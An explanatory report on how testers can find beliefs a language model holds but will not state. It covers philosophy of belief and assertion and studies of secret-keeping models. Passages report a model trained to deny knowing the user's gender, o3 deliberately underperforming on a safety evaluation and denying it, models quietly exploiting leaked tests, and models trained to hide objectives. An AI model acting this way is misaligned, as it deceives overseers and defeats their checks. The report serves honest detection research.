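# Finding out what an AI model believes when it does not say it

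## What it means for a model to believe something it would not say

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People who check these systems for safety often need to know what a model treats as true, for example whether it treats its current task as a test, or what it has picked up about the user. The easiest way to find out is to ask, but the answer can mislead. A model may use a piece of information in reply after reply and still deny having it when asked, so researchers have looked for ways to establish what a model believes without relying on its own reports.

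*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes a model deliberately trained to use a fact that it denies knowing. The researchers further trained Gemma 2 9B, an openly available model, on 500 questions users might ask about themselves, on subjects such as health guidelines and lifestyle, where a good answer depends on the user's gender. In one version, the training answers always suited a woman, though no example stated that the user was one. Other examples trained the model to deny knowing the user's gender. The resulting model gives advice that fits a woman, but when a user asks "Just between us, what's my gender?" it replies that it has no information about that. To check that the model had learned the fact, the researchers gave it questions with two possible answers, where the right answer depends on the user's gender and the question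 contains no clue to it. The original Gemma scored at about chance, while the retrained model did roughly as well as the original does when its prompt states the user's gender.

A natural description of this model is that it believes the user is a woman but does not say so. A reader could accept that the model does not say this and still doubt that it has the belief.

### Sentences, propositions and beliefs

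A sentence is a string of words, and a proposition is what the sentence expresses, which is either true or false. "Snow is white" and "La neige est blanche" are two sentences that express the same proposition. Here, a model asserts a sentence when it outputs the sentence as its own answer, rather than as a quotation or a line in a story that the user requested.

Belief is an attitude to a proposition. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) groups it with desire, intention and supposition as "propositional attitudes" and gives practical reasons for distinguishing them. The concepts *kill* and *humans* may both be active in a system that represents "Don't kill humans". A system may represent the outbreak of a war because it believes the war has happened or because the war is its goal. So signs of the concept *female* inside the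 gender model would not by themselves be evidence that it believes the user is female. The concept has to belong to a proposition about the user, and the model has to treat that proposition as true.

Belief also comes in degrees, which philosophers call credences. Someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain today thinks there is a one in four chance of rain. A tester who wants a yes-or-no answer about whether a model believes something therefore has to choose a cut-off. A system can also lack a belief without believing the opposite. If its credence in a proposition is 0.5, it believes neither the proposition nor its negation.

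In this report, a model believes a proposition if it treats the proposition as true in its processing and its behaviour. How strict this definition should be is debatable. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) offers two semi-formal definitions. On the weaker one, a model believes p when it assigns p high confidence compared with the alternatives, such as other cities when p is "Berlin is the capital of Germany". The sentence's probability alone is not enough, because most models give a fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence. The stronger definition also requires the model to believe whatever follows from p and nothing that implies p is false. Hardly anyone fully meets that standard, and a test can check only a sample of the consequences.

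Fierro and colleagues describe an extreme view that a model knows whatever it outputs, and they object that this confuses assertion with knowledge and belief. Anyone looking for unexpressed beliefs has another reason to reject the view, because if believing were the same as outputting, such beliefs would be impossible by definition.

### Stored beliefs and active ones

A rough picture of how a language model works is enough to see where in it a belief might be. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, gives a plain one. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through many layers. At each layer, the list for a token takes in information from the tokens before it, so in "The cat sat on the" the numbers for "sat" can come to encode that the cat is the subject.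 From the final list, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The program picks a likely one, adds it to the text and runs again. The numbers the model computes along the way are called activations, and it computes new ones for every text. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model does these computations. Training sets the weights, and they normally don't change while people use the model.

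This division corresponds to an old distinction in philosophy. Someone who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France, though they are not thinking about it. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, a standing belief like this would be in the weights, and a judgement the system is making at the moment would be in the activations. This report calls the first "stored" and the second "active".

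A fact that a user writes into the prompt shapes the activations for that conversation but leaves the weights unchanged, so a belief can be active without being stored. A stored belief can also be inactive, which causes testers more trouble because it may be inactive exactly when somebody asks about it. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model trained to keep a secret can refuse a question without using the secret, so the secret is present in the activations in only a fraction of the refusals. Failing to detect a belief during a refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it. It is better to examine the activations when the model needs the fact to answer, as when the user asks for health advice.

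### Assent and silence

In ordinary life people pass from what someone says to what that person believes without noticing a step. Kripke (1979), in *A Puzzle about Belief*, wrote the step down and called it the disquotational principle: when normal speakers of English reflect and then sincerely assent to "p", they believe that p. Each qualification does some work. A normal speaker uses the words with their standard meanings. Reflection excludes slips and momentary confusion, and sincerity excludes lying, acting and irony. The principle runs in one direction only:

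SincereAssent("p") → B(p)

Here B(p) means that the speaker believes p. Nothing follows from this about a speaker who does not assent. To get from silence to absence of belief one needs the stronger, two-way form that Kripke states next, on which a normal speaker who is not reticent is disposed to assent to "p" exactly when that speaker believes it:

¬Reticent → (DisposedToAssent("p") ↔ B(p))

The clause about reticence is there because people keep beliefs to themselves out of shyness, to avoid offence or from a wish for secrecy. If a speaker has no disposition to assent to p, the stronger form implies only that the speaker either does not believe p or is reticent. A tester must therefore rule out reticence before treating silence as evidence of anything. But when a model may be secretive, the tester is trying to find out whether it is reticent, and assuming that it isn't would presuppose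 the answer.

Kripke mentions a variant in which speakers have a separate sign for "I have no belief about that". The gender model gives this sign when it replies that it has no information, but it does so because of its training, so the reply is not good evidence that it lacks a belief. Outright denial is also inconclusive. Kripke allows that sincere assent to "not p" shows a lack of belief in p, provided the speaker is logical enough not to hold two flatly contradictory beliefs at once. But the assent must be sincere, and there is no ready independent way to check a model's sincerity.

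Even the one-way principle is somewhat harder to apply to models. Kripke considers a man who assents to "Jones is a doctor" but not to "Jones is a physician", and concludes that the man is confused and that the principle does not straightforwardly apply to him until he resolves the confusion. Language models show this pattern more often than people do. Fierro and colleagues describe a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. A single answer from such a model is poor evidence that it holds a belief or that it lacks one.

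### Five reasons a belief goes unexpressed

A model may withhold a belief that no one taught it to withhold. Cywiński and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's model o3 deliberately did badly on a fictional safety evaluation and denied it when asked. They also cite models that exploited accidentally leaked information, such as test cases for a programming problem, without disclosing it. In the programming example, the model's behavior is evidence of its belief, because it would have little reason to tailor a program to the leaked tests unless it believed they were the real ones.

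The gender model is an example of trained denial. Researchers chose a fact and trained the model to deny knowing it, which makes the model a good test case but a somewhat artificial one. Cywiński and colleagues concede that secrets arising during ordinary, many-stage training may be more scattered across the network.

A model may fail to say something it believes because the prompt does not elicit it. Chalmers discusses an experiment in which researchers altered a model's weights so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The change also affected related answers, and the model would advise a traveller who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not elicit the tower's name. One could say that the model believes the tower is in Rome but that some prompts fail to bring the belief out. Chalmers instead reads the result as a sign that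 the edit had not produced a robust representation of the proposition. Nearly all cases of this kind allow both readings, and only further tests of whether the model uses the proposition elsewhere can favour one of them.

Usually, a model doesn't express a belief because nobody has asked about it. In a conversation about tax, for example, it doesn't express what it has stored about the tides or the rules of cricket. Chalmers notes that a system that believes p arguably also has the standing belief that p or q, for every q. If so, it has infinitely many beliefs, and no complete list of them could exist. The model would express most of these beliefs if asked about them.

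Finally, a model may have no words for what it represents. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as F5 D6 C3, with no description of the board or the rules. They then trained probes, small classifiers that take a network's activations as input, to tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. When the experimenters changed the activations for a black tile on e4 into those for a white one, the network's moves changed to suit the altered board. The network arguably treats "There is a black tile on e4" as true, but it could never assert this, because its vocabulary consists only of moves. A human tester can at least write this proposition down in English; propositions that no available language expresses raise harder problems.

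These reasons call for different remedies. Asking more questions will reveal beliefs that nobody has asked about, and rewording a question may help when the model fails to put a belief into words. Neither approach may work on a model trained to deny what it believes, and the Othello network can't be asked questions at all.

### Stating the claim

The general claim about a model can be written in one line:

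∃p (B(p) ∧ ∀s (Expresses(s,p) → ¬WouldAssert(s)))

The claim that a model believes something it would not say means that the model believes some proposition p and would not assert any sentence that expresses p. A proposition that makes the claim true is called a witness. For the gender model, the witness is "The user is a woman".

The second half covers all sentences that express p, so avoiding one wording is not enough. If the model denies that the user is a woman and then mentions that the user is female, it has expressed the belief. Sentences in other languages count too, as Kripke's main example illustrates. Pierre, who speaks only French, hears about London and sincerely says "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to a run-down part of London, learns English from his neighbours without translating, and comes to assent to "London is not pretty". He never realises that the two names refer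 to the same city, and he does not take back what he said in French. A tester who interviewed Pierre only in English would never hear him call London pretty, and might record as unexpressed a belief that he would readily have expressed in French.

The example also exposes a weakness in the formula's relation Expresses(s,p), since it is unclear when two sentences express the same thing for a given speaker. If we apply the disquotational principle in each language and translate in the ordinary way, Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that it is not, although he has made no mistake in logic. Kripke offers no solution, but argues that any account of belief has to address the puzzle. Models may raise the same difficulty. Chalmers notes that the method behind the Eiffel Tower edit seems to work on words more than on concepts, treating "Cheese" and "Fromage" quite separately.

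When no sentence expresses p, the second half of the formula is trivially true because it has nothing to exclude. Wordless beliefs therefore count as unexpressed, which is the right result for the Othello network if s ranges over the sentences the network can form.

WouldAssert must be defined relative to a set of prompts C, because a model's assertions are replies to particular inputs. The claim is that the model would not assert s *in response to any prompt in C*. If the model's beliefs are held fixed, enlarging C can only reduce the number that count as unexpressed, because each new prompt is another chance for the model to state them. The tester's choice of C can therefore decide the result. Cywiński and colleagues often got their model to reveal the user's gender by writing the opening words of its reply and letting it continue. The model has expressed its belief if C includes such prompts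 and continuing someone else's words counts as an assertion, but it usually has not if C contains only ordinary questions.

A model also picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities, so almost any sentence has a tiny chance of appearing. "Would assert" must therefore mean something like "asserts in more than a stated share of replies". When Cywiński and colleagues evaluated the gender model, they drew ten replies to each of 100 prompts. That is enough to catch a sentence that appears regularly, but not to rule out one that appears once in ten thousand replies.

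The claim can be trivially true. With a finite set of prompts and a limit on reply length, a model can assert only finitely many sentences. If it has infinitely many stored beliefs of the form "p or q", nearly all of them go unexpressed, so every model satisfies the formula. Safety testers care about a narrower case, in which a belief stays unexpressed even though some prompts in C are direct questions about it. Chalmers, who wants a running log of a system's attitudes, faces the same problem and proposes recording only the active ones, the most significant ones, or those that match a particular search.

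### Three kinds of finding

A tester investigating whether a model believes something it would not say may identify a specific example, find good reason to think one exists without identifying it, or conclude that there is none. These conclusions require quite different evidence.

Showing that a model believes something it would not say requires two kinds of evidence about the same proposition. The evidence that the model believes it must come from something other than the model's assertions, for instance from its activations or from choices that would be odd if it did not treat the proposition as true. The evidence that the model would not assert it must cover a reasonable range of wordings, languages and prompts. The gender model meets the requirement for belief because its answers to the two-way questions are far better than chance. This was easier to test because the researchers had planted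 the proposition in the model and so knew which one to look for.

A tester can know that a model has unexpressed beliefs without knowing which ones they are. Suppose that a test wrongly marks as believed 2 per cent of the propositions that a model does not believe, and that a tester applies it to 1,000 propositions that the model will not assert even when asked. If the model believed none of them, the test should mark about 20. If it marks 60, and the errors do not come in clusters, then some of the marked propositions are almost certainly unexpressed beliefs, though any one mark may still be an error. This argument depends on the test's false-positive rate, the 2 per cent. If the tester guessed that rate, or measured it on propositions of a different sort, the 60 marks do not show that the model has unexpressed beliefs.

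The claim that there is no witness is the negation of the formula, and it amounts to this:

∀p (B(p) → ∃s (Expresses(s,p) ∧ WouldAssert(s)))

No list of tests can establish that a model would express everything it believes under some prompt in C, because there are endlessly many propositions and some may have no sentence that expresses them. If the "p or q" argument holds, the claim is also false for any model with a finite C. A tester can support a narrower claim, that the model has no unexpressed beliefs among the propositions on a given list. This requires both negative results and an estimate of how often the test misses a belief the model has. Misses can be common, as shown by refusals in which a secret-keeping model never activates its secret. A low false-positive rate doesn't show that misses are rare, because a test that never reports a belief has a false-positive rate of zero and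 still misses every belief.

### Whether models have beliefs at all

A language model can believe something it would not say only if it can have beliefs at all, which philosophers dispute. Representationalists hold that to believe p is to have an internal state that represents p and plays the right causal role. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models have internal representations according to several leading theories of representation, and they use the Othello network as a main piece of evidence. They find it harder to judge whether these states play the right causal role, because a state that guides behaviour under one prompt but not under a slight rewording may be too unstable to count as a belief.

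Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024, *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*). On this view, no particular internal state has to correspond to each belief, and the system need not be conscious or intelligent.

The two views disagree about silent beliefs, which matters for testing. If a probe finds a state that represents p, but that state makes no difference to anything the model does or would do, an interpretationist has no reason to call it a belief. Many representationalists would hesitate too, because a state that affects nothing hardly has the causal role of a belief. Both camps can more easily attribute a belief to the gender model, because the supposed belief explains a pattern in its advice.

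Sceptics hold that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries or printing presses, which pass on what people have written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions of their own. Lederman and Mahowald call this view "bibliotechnism" and defend it up to a point, arguing that even new sentences from a model can inherit their meaning from the human text in its training data. But they doubt that the view can account for new names. A model can invent a name for an object that it has just made up, and the name cannot inherit its meaning from human text because no human text used it for that object. The case would be easy to explain if the model had beliefs and intentions, but only someone who already leans towards interpretationism will take that as a reason to think it does.

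Other sceptics object that a model trained on text has no contact with the things that words stand for, or that it has only memorised its data. Goldstein and Levinstein answer the first objection by saying that cats cause texts about cats, which shape the model, and that representing the world may be a good way to predict the next word. They answer the second by pointing out that the Othello network played just as well in a quarter of the game's possibilities that its training had left out. These replies support the claim that models represent the world, but they do not show that models have beliefs in the full sense, connected to desires and lasting plans. Goldstein and Levinstein leave that question open.

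Goldstein and Levinstein think the instability of models' answers may be the most serious threat to attributing beliefs to them. One reply they suggest is that the beliefs may be stable but the model's words do not track them. If so, inconsistent answers are a symptom of unexpressed belief. They also consider treating each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs. Chalmers compares such cases to people who are in between believing and not believing. Inconsistency fits all three accounts, so a tester cannot use it alone as evidence that a model is holding something back.

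Chalmers proposes defining generalised propositional attitudes that do not require a mind, so that work can continue while the dispute is unresolved. A thermostat may have no beliefs in the ordinary sense, but it plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 as its goal, and these descriptions help explain what it does. The working definition of belief given earlier also does not require a mind, so it supports fewer conclusions than the ordinary sense does. Lying, for example, requires an intention to deceive, so showing that a model has an unexpressed belief in this sense does not show that it lied.

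## Asking the model

Every form of direct questioning relies on the model's own output, which is a problem when the model would not assert the belief being tested. But the forms fail in different ways, and some give a tester more information than a plain answer would.

### Open questions and yes-or-no questions

An open question, such as "What have you worked out about me?", does not mention a specific claim, so the answer may include something the tester had not thought of. But the model can mention only a tiny fraction of its beliefs, so the tester can infer almost nothing from an omission.

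To ask a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the user a woman?", the tester must already have a proposition in mind, which the model can only confirm or deny. The format can also cause errors. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers altered a model's activations and asked it whether anything had changed. The model answered "yes" more often, but part of the rise came from a general shift towards "yes", not because the model had detected the change. To catch this, a tester can also ask about the proposition's negation and about similar propositions that the model has no reason to believe.

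It also matters whether the question is about p or about the belief. "Is it true that the user is a woman?" is about the user, while "Do you believe that the user is a woman?" is about the model. A sincere and competent speaker gives the same answer to both, but models have mixed up the two kinds of question. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models on questions of the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?", to which the answer is always yes. The models were right 92.1 per cent of the time when p was true and 54.4 per cent when it was false. GPT-4o was told that a user believed that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis, and replied that it could not determine whether the user believed it. Newer models may do better, and these questions were about the user's beliefs, not the model's. Still, a model can answer a question about belief as if it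 were about the facts, so it is sensible to ask both and look into any disagreement.

### Asking many times

A model picks its tokens at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Some researchers therefore repeat the question and treat the frequency of an answer as the model's credence in it. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) gives the example of a model that names David Fincher in 95 of 100 replies to "Who directed Fight Club?" The model's credence that he directed it would be about 95 per cent.

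The same approach puts a limit on answers that never appear. If an answer has probability x in each of n independent replies, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − x)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for x gives

x = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A tester who has not seen the answer in 1,000 replies can say with 95 per cent confidence that its probability is below about 0.3 per cent. Lowering this limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 replies.

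Paraphrasing the question tests more wordings but leaves fewer replies for each. Ten replies to each of 100 wordings add up to 1,000, but the 0.3 per cent is then a limit on the average across the wordings. For any single wording the tester has only ten replies, which are compatible with a probability as high as 26 per cent. The test could easily miss a belief that only one unusual wording brings out.

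The limit also depends on settings that the user controls. A model gives each token k a raw score x_k, and a setting called temperature, T, determines how the scores become probabilities:

P(k) = e^(x_k/T) / Σᵢ e^(xᵢ/T)

Suppose a question has two possible one-token answers, with probabilities of 75 and 25 per cent at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5 they become 90 and 10 per cent, though the model itself has not changed. Another common setting, top-p sampling, limits the choice to the smallest group of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total. An answer outside that group will never appear, however many replies the tester collects. Keeling and Street suggest that a temperature of 1 with no cut-off is the least arbitrary choice, because it matches the conditions of training. Even then, they argue, nobody has explained why the frequencies of a model's answers should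 reflect its credences.

Even if the tester gets all of this right, the result shows only that the model would not assert p under these prompts, and is not evidence about whether the model believes p.

### Reading the probabilities

A tester with access to the model's output probabilities can calculate the probability of an answer without waiting for the model to give it. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so for "David Fincher" it is the probability of "David" after the question, times the probability of "Fincher" after "David". This can reveal that a model ranks a rarely given answer well above the alternatives. But an answer's probability can be split among many wordings ("Fincher", "It was David Fincher"), and a long or unusual wording gets a low score regardless of what the model believes.

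Asking for a verdict avoids part of this problem. The tester writes "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and reads off the probability of "True". This works for any proposition that someone can write down, and every proposition gets the same short answers. The difficulty is in getting from the probability of a word to a credence in a proposition. Keeling and Street consider three rules, which they state for "Yes" and which could equally be stated for "True":

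- credence = P("Yes")
- credence = P("Yes" and its synonyms)
- credence = P("Yes" and its synonyms) / P("Yes", "No" and the synonyms of both)

Asked whether a proposition is true, a model might give 50 per cent to "Yes", 10 per cent to "Sure" and "Absolutely" together, 20 per cent to "No" and its synonyms, 12 per cent to "Probably" and the rest to irrelevant words. The rules put its credence at 50, 60 and 75 per cent. None of them accounts for "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the proposition, and there is no obvious way to combine a 12 per cent chance of "Probably" with a 50 per cent chance of "Yes". Rewording the question also changes the probabilities. Keeling and Street conclude that it is at best unclear how to infer credences from these probabilities.

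These objections apply to an honest model. If a model has learned to deny p, the training has changed the probabilities that the tester reads, and "True" may score close to zero. Comparing statements could still help. If the conversation contains no clue to the user's sex or handedness, but the model gives "The user is a woman" a noticeably different score from "The user is left-handed", the difference needs an explanation. Even an unusually firm denial would be a clue, though only that p has some special status for the model. Activations may contain information that these probabilities lack, and a later section compares the two.

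### Stated confidence

The tester can also ask, "How confident are you, from 0 to 100 per cent, that Fincher directed Fight Club?" The model samples the number like any other text, so Keeling and Street object that a single report depends partly on chance. Averaging many reports brings back the problems of repeated sampling. Even accurate numbers may not reflect the model's own confidence. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, 80 per cent of the statements it rates at 80 per cent are true, but it could achieve this by imitating a well-calibrated person. A model that withholds a belief can state a low number as easily as it can answer "no", which is one reason a later section compares stated numbers with the model's decisions.

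Keeling and Street's doubts are philosophical, but experiments also suggest that asking for a number can disturb what the number is supposed to measure. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models hold 100 conversations of ten turns each. After each turn they asked the model to rate, from 0 to 9, how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was, and they compared the ratings with probes for the same states. Where rating and probe were clearly associated, the probe explained 2.0 per cent of the variation in the ratings when read before the question and 13.6 per cent when read after it. Asking the question moved the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and asking about the length of the previous reply moved it just as far.

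Those measure something like mood, which may be easier to change than a belief about who directed a film. But a belief about the conversation, such as whether it is a test, could well change when someone asks about it.

### Is there anything you believe that you would not say?

All these forms except the open question require the tester to specify a proposition. The tester could instead ask, "Is there anything you believe that you would not say?" If the model replies "Yes, that the user is a woman", it has asserted what it supposedly would not assert. But it can also reply with just "Yes", which asserts that such a belief exists without identifying it.

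Let A(p) mean that the model would assert some sentence expressing p in response to some prompt in C, the set of prompts under consideration. The general claim, q, is then

q = ∃p (B(p) ∧ ¬A(p))

If C includes the general question, the model answers "yes", and q is true, then there is some witness w that the model believes and would not assert. Since the model does assert q, w must be a different proposition from q. A true "yes" therefore always depends on some further belief that the model would not assert.

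Let q be the claim that the model believes something it would not assert. Suppose a model believes q, would not assert q, and would assert everything else it believes. Then q is true, because q itself is a belief the model would not assert. If the model instead answers "yes" when asked whether q is true, it would now assert everything it believes, so the answer is false. The "yes" can still be true if "would not assert" means "would not have asserted unless you asked", because the claim then covers a smaller set of prompts that excludes this question.

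In practice, a tester learns little from asking a model whether it has beliefs it does not state. A model that hides nothing can truthfully answer "yes", because believing p commits it to believing "p or q" for endless values of q, and it cannot state them all. It might also answer "yes" because it was trained on text claiming that AI systems have hidden beliefs. We would expect a model that is hiding something to answer "no".

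### Prior's paradoxes

The claim q is about all propositions, including q. The logician Arthur Prior showed in the early 1960s that general claims of this kind have strange consequences when someone believes them. Let r be "Everything I believe is false":

r = ∀p (B(p) → ¬p)

Suppose a model believes r, the claim that all of its beliefs are false. If r were true, it would be false, since it is one of those beliefs. So r is false, and the model must have at least one other belief that is true. It is odd that logic alone can establish this, because it seems possible for a model to believe r and have no other beliefs, or only false ones.

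The proof doesn't depend on what belief is like. It also works for "says that", "fears that" and "believes and would not assert that". So a model that secretly believes that all its secret beliefs are false must have a second secret belief, which is true. The result about q is weaker, because a further belief follows only if the model's "yes" is true, and it may be false.

Prior was willing to accept that circumstances can sometimes make a particular thought impossible. Another response, which goes back to Bertrand Russell, sorts propositions into levels and allows a general claim to cover only those on lower levels. A tester can follow Russell's example, without settling the logic, by asking about a finite list of propositions about the user or the task. The answer is not on the list, so it cannot be its own witness. The list also excludes the endless "or" beliefs.

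### Narrowing down a list

After a "yes", a tester with a finite list of propositions can identify the belief by asking more questions. Suppose that exactly one of 10,000 numbered propositions is a belief that the model would not assert. The tester asks whether it is among the first 5,000, then keeps halving the remaining group. Fourteen truthful answers are enough, because they can distinguish 2¹⁴ = 16,384 propositions, while thirteen can distinguish only 8,192.

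None of those answers expresses the belief, so by the formula it is still unexpressed, although the tester now knows what it is. The method would therefore work on a model trained to avoid certain sentences but otherwise answer truthfully, if the model could tell where its belief was on the list.

This search doesn't work on a model that withholds the belief itself. One false answer sends the search into the wrong half of the list, and the later answers may not show where the error occurred. Asking each question several times would correct random slips but not consistent denial. Refusing to answer is more likely to reveal the belief, because if the model refuses only when the group contains its secret, each refusal amounts to a "yes". To hide the belief, it has to refuse or deny for every group, as the gender model does when it replies that it has no information.

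### Moore's paradox

Naming a belief that one would not assert is self-defeating in much the same way as saying "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is," an example the philosopher G. E. Moore made famous. The sentence may be true, since it can rain without the speaker believing it, but nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, and the second half of the sentence contradicts this. If models asserted only what they believed, testers could at least trust what they did assert.

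In *Assertion and Belief* (October 2026), Zheng, Cao and colleagues report what they describe as the first test of Moore's paradox in language models. They tested 12 models, eleven with open weights and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. They turned each of 200 propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", into a Moorean sentence ("..., but I don't believe that"), a coherent one ("..., but that's okay") and a contradiction ("..., but it isn't"). They told the models that a person called Robin had sincerely said the sentence and asked whether it made sense. Overall, the models, like people, accepted the coherent sentences most often, the Moorean sentences less often and the contradictions least often.

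To check that the models were not just reacting to a familiar string of words, the researchers kept the sentence but changed the situation. Robin was now in a classroom, reading a line aloud from a worksheet and adding a comment of her own. Reading a line aloud does not commit anyone to believing it, so the sentence should no longer seem odd. The share of answers accepting the Moorean sentence rose by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and by 40 when they did not. Acceptance of the coherent sentence rose by 6 and 15 points, respectively. For a Moorean sentence that was not on the worksheet ("It's my turn, but I don't believe that"), acceptance fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without. Most of the models therefore responded to the difference between asserting a line and reading it aloud.

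The researchers then asked where these judgements came from. They described 12 situations that differed in Robin's evidence, her beliefs and what she was doing. As speakers, the models rated how likely she was to say each of four sentences in each situation. Separately, as listeners, they rated how likely each situation was when she said a given sentence. Most models, as speakers, expected Robin to assert only what she believed. If she had evidence that a glass skywalk was safe but did not believe it, they expected her to say that it was not safe. As listeners, the same models often took the Moorean sentence to come from Robin in that kind of situation, even though they had ruled it out as speakers. With reasoning on, listeners made this error in 27 to 58 per cent of the situations that the speaker ratings excluded, depending on the model family. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models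 recall the paradox as a fact about sentences and don't work it out from what a speaker must believe. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per cent of their written reasoning.

Even a perfect score would not show that a model follows the norm, because all the judgements were about Robin. The study did not measure how the model's own assertions relate to its own beliefs. Liars break the norm, but they know it and rely on it, because a lie works only if listeners take assertion as a sign of belief.

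### Training models to report

Further training may stop a model from denying what it believes. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on only 770 examples. In each, the model answers a factual question, rightly or wrongly, and then answers truthfully when asked whether its reply was correct. The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a second objective, such as obtaining the user's email address, which it was told to keep confidential. Afterwards they asked whether it had a hidden objective. They scored the answers by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards both catching hidden objectives and avoiding false admissions. The original model scored 0 because it always denied having a hidden objective. The retrained model scored 0.98, and with further questions it revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task. It denied or refused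 more often when the questions were worded more openly and did not begin with a multiple-choice question.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers collected hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in ten attempts out of ten, usually with the same wrong answer. When they used the true answers to decide which errors the model should be trained to admit, most of the training's effect on hidden objectives disappeared. Much of it came back when they instead used the answers the model apparently believed. The method thus seems to teach a model to report what it believes, although the researchers had to infer those beliefs from its answers.

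There are two reasons for caution. First, retraining made the model less obedient. It followed system instructions over conflicting user instructions 61 per cent of the time, down from 72, so it may have made some of its admissions because it was less likely to follow the instruction to keep quiet. Second, the secret was in the prompt, and Li and colleagues warn that objectives acquired through training might behave differently, and that a model might not be able to put them into words.

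OpenAI has experimented with rewarding honesty separately from task performance. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, describe training in which a model finishes a task and then writes a "confession", a report on whether it did what it was supposed to do. The reward for the confession depends only on honesty, and admitting to cheating does not reduce the reward for the task. They argue that honesty will usually be the easier way to earn the confession reward. Even if a lie would fool the judge half the time, the truth earns more reward on average as long as the judge can verify it more than half the time. In one experiment, the model learned to fool a weak judge about the number of words in its sentences, yet the accuracy of its confessions to the same judge rose to nearly 100 per cent.

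On a test of deliberate underperformance, however, training appeared to make confessions worse. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a threatened consequence of scoring well. Barak and colleagues also point out that a model might answer questions honestly and still not mention things people never thought to ask about.

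In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe a hidden behaviour in answer to questions that do not name it. They made hundreds of copies of one model, each with a different known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks. Then they trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, to make any copy describe its own behaviour when asked a question such as whether it had unusual characteristics. They tested the adapter on 56 other models that had hidden behaviours and had been trained not to confess them. An automated investigator identified the behaviour 59 per cent of the time with the adapter, compared with 53 per cent with the next-best tool.

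The adapter also produces many false reports, particularly of behaviours from its own training examples. In one test, it reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0 per cent of replies from two models that did underperform on purpose, and in 15.8 per cent of replies from models that did not. A single report of this kind is therefore weak evidence, because it is only about twice as likely when the model is underperforming on purpose. The adapter also reports behaviour rather than the aim behind it. When applied to a model with dozens of trained habits that all served to please an automated grader, it revealed 16 of 52 habits but never that aim.

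### Whether a report depends on the state it describes

A model can correctly report a state without consulting it. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer, a common type of neural network, because it was trained to say so. Lindsey requires a genuine introspective report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes, through internal processes rather than the model's reading of its own earlier output. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) also requires a causal connection, and *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) notes the same concern about accurate reports that don't depend on what they describe. Without this causal connection, an adapter could pass a test made of implanted habits by guessing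 which ones testers tend to implant, then fail on a belief that nobody had planted.

Researchers can test whether a model's report depends on its internal state by changing the state and seeing whether the report changes too. Zou and colleagues showed three small models a text with ten labelled positions. In some runs they added a concept's pattern of activity to the activations at one position, without changing the text. The model had to name the position or answer "none". Guessing among the positions would be right 10 per cent of the time. The models were right 44 to 66 per cent of the time on average, so their answers drew on their activations. However, when no pattern had been added, one of the models still named a position in 37 per cent of runs.

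Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two groups of attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. One group influences whether the model reports a change, and the other helps select the position. When they reset the first group to its values from an unaltered run, the models answered "none" much more often, even though the second group was still supplying the position. The experiment shows that a model can carry the information needed to answer a question and still answer that there is nothing to report, although an injected pattern is not a belief and the researchers blocked the report themselves.

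## Drawing up the candidate propositions

A tester who cannot trust a model's reports can write down propositions and test whether the model believes each one. The results apply only to those propositions. If a tester checks 500 statements about a user's health and finds no unexpressed belief, the model may still have concluded that the user is lying about their age. A good test could detect the gender model's unexpressed belief if the list included "The user is a woman", but not if the list were about geography.

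### What a complete list would contain

In the ideal version, which Chalmers calls "thought logging", a system would take a full description of a network's computations and produce a running list of its beliefs, goals and other attitudes. His toy log for a chess program records the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. He borrows a format for the entries from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined working out what a man called Karl believes and desires from the physical facts about him. An entry states that Karl believes, at time t and to degree d, what a given sentence expresses in context c.

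Even in a short list, each candidate needs to specify the conversation and the point in it. "The user is a woman" expresses a different proposition in each conversation with a different user, and a model may believe "This is a test" at the tenth message but not at the first.

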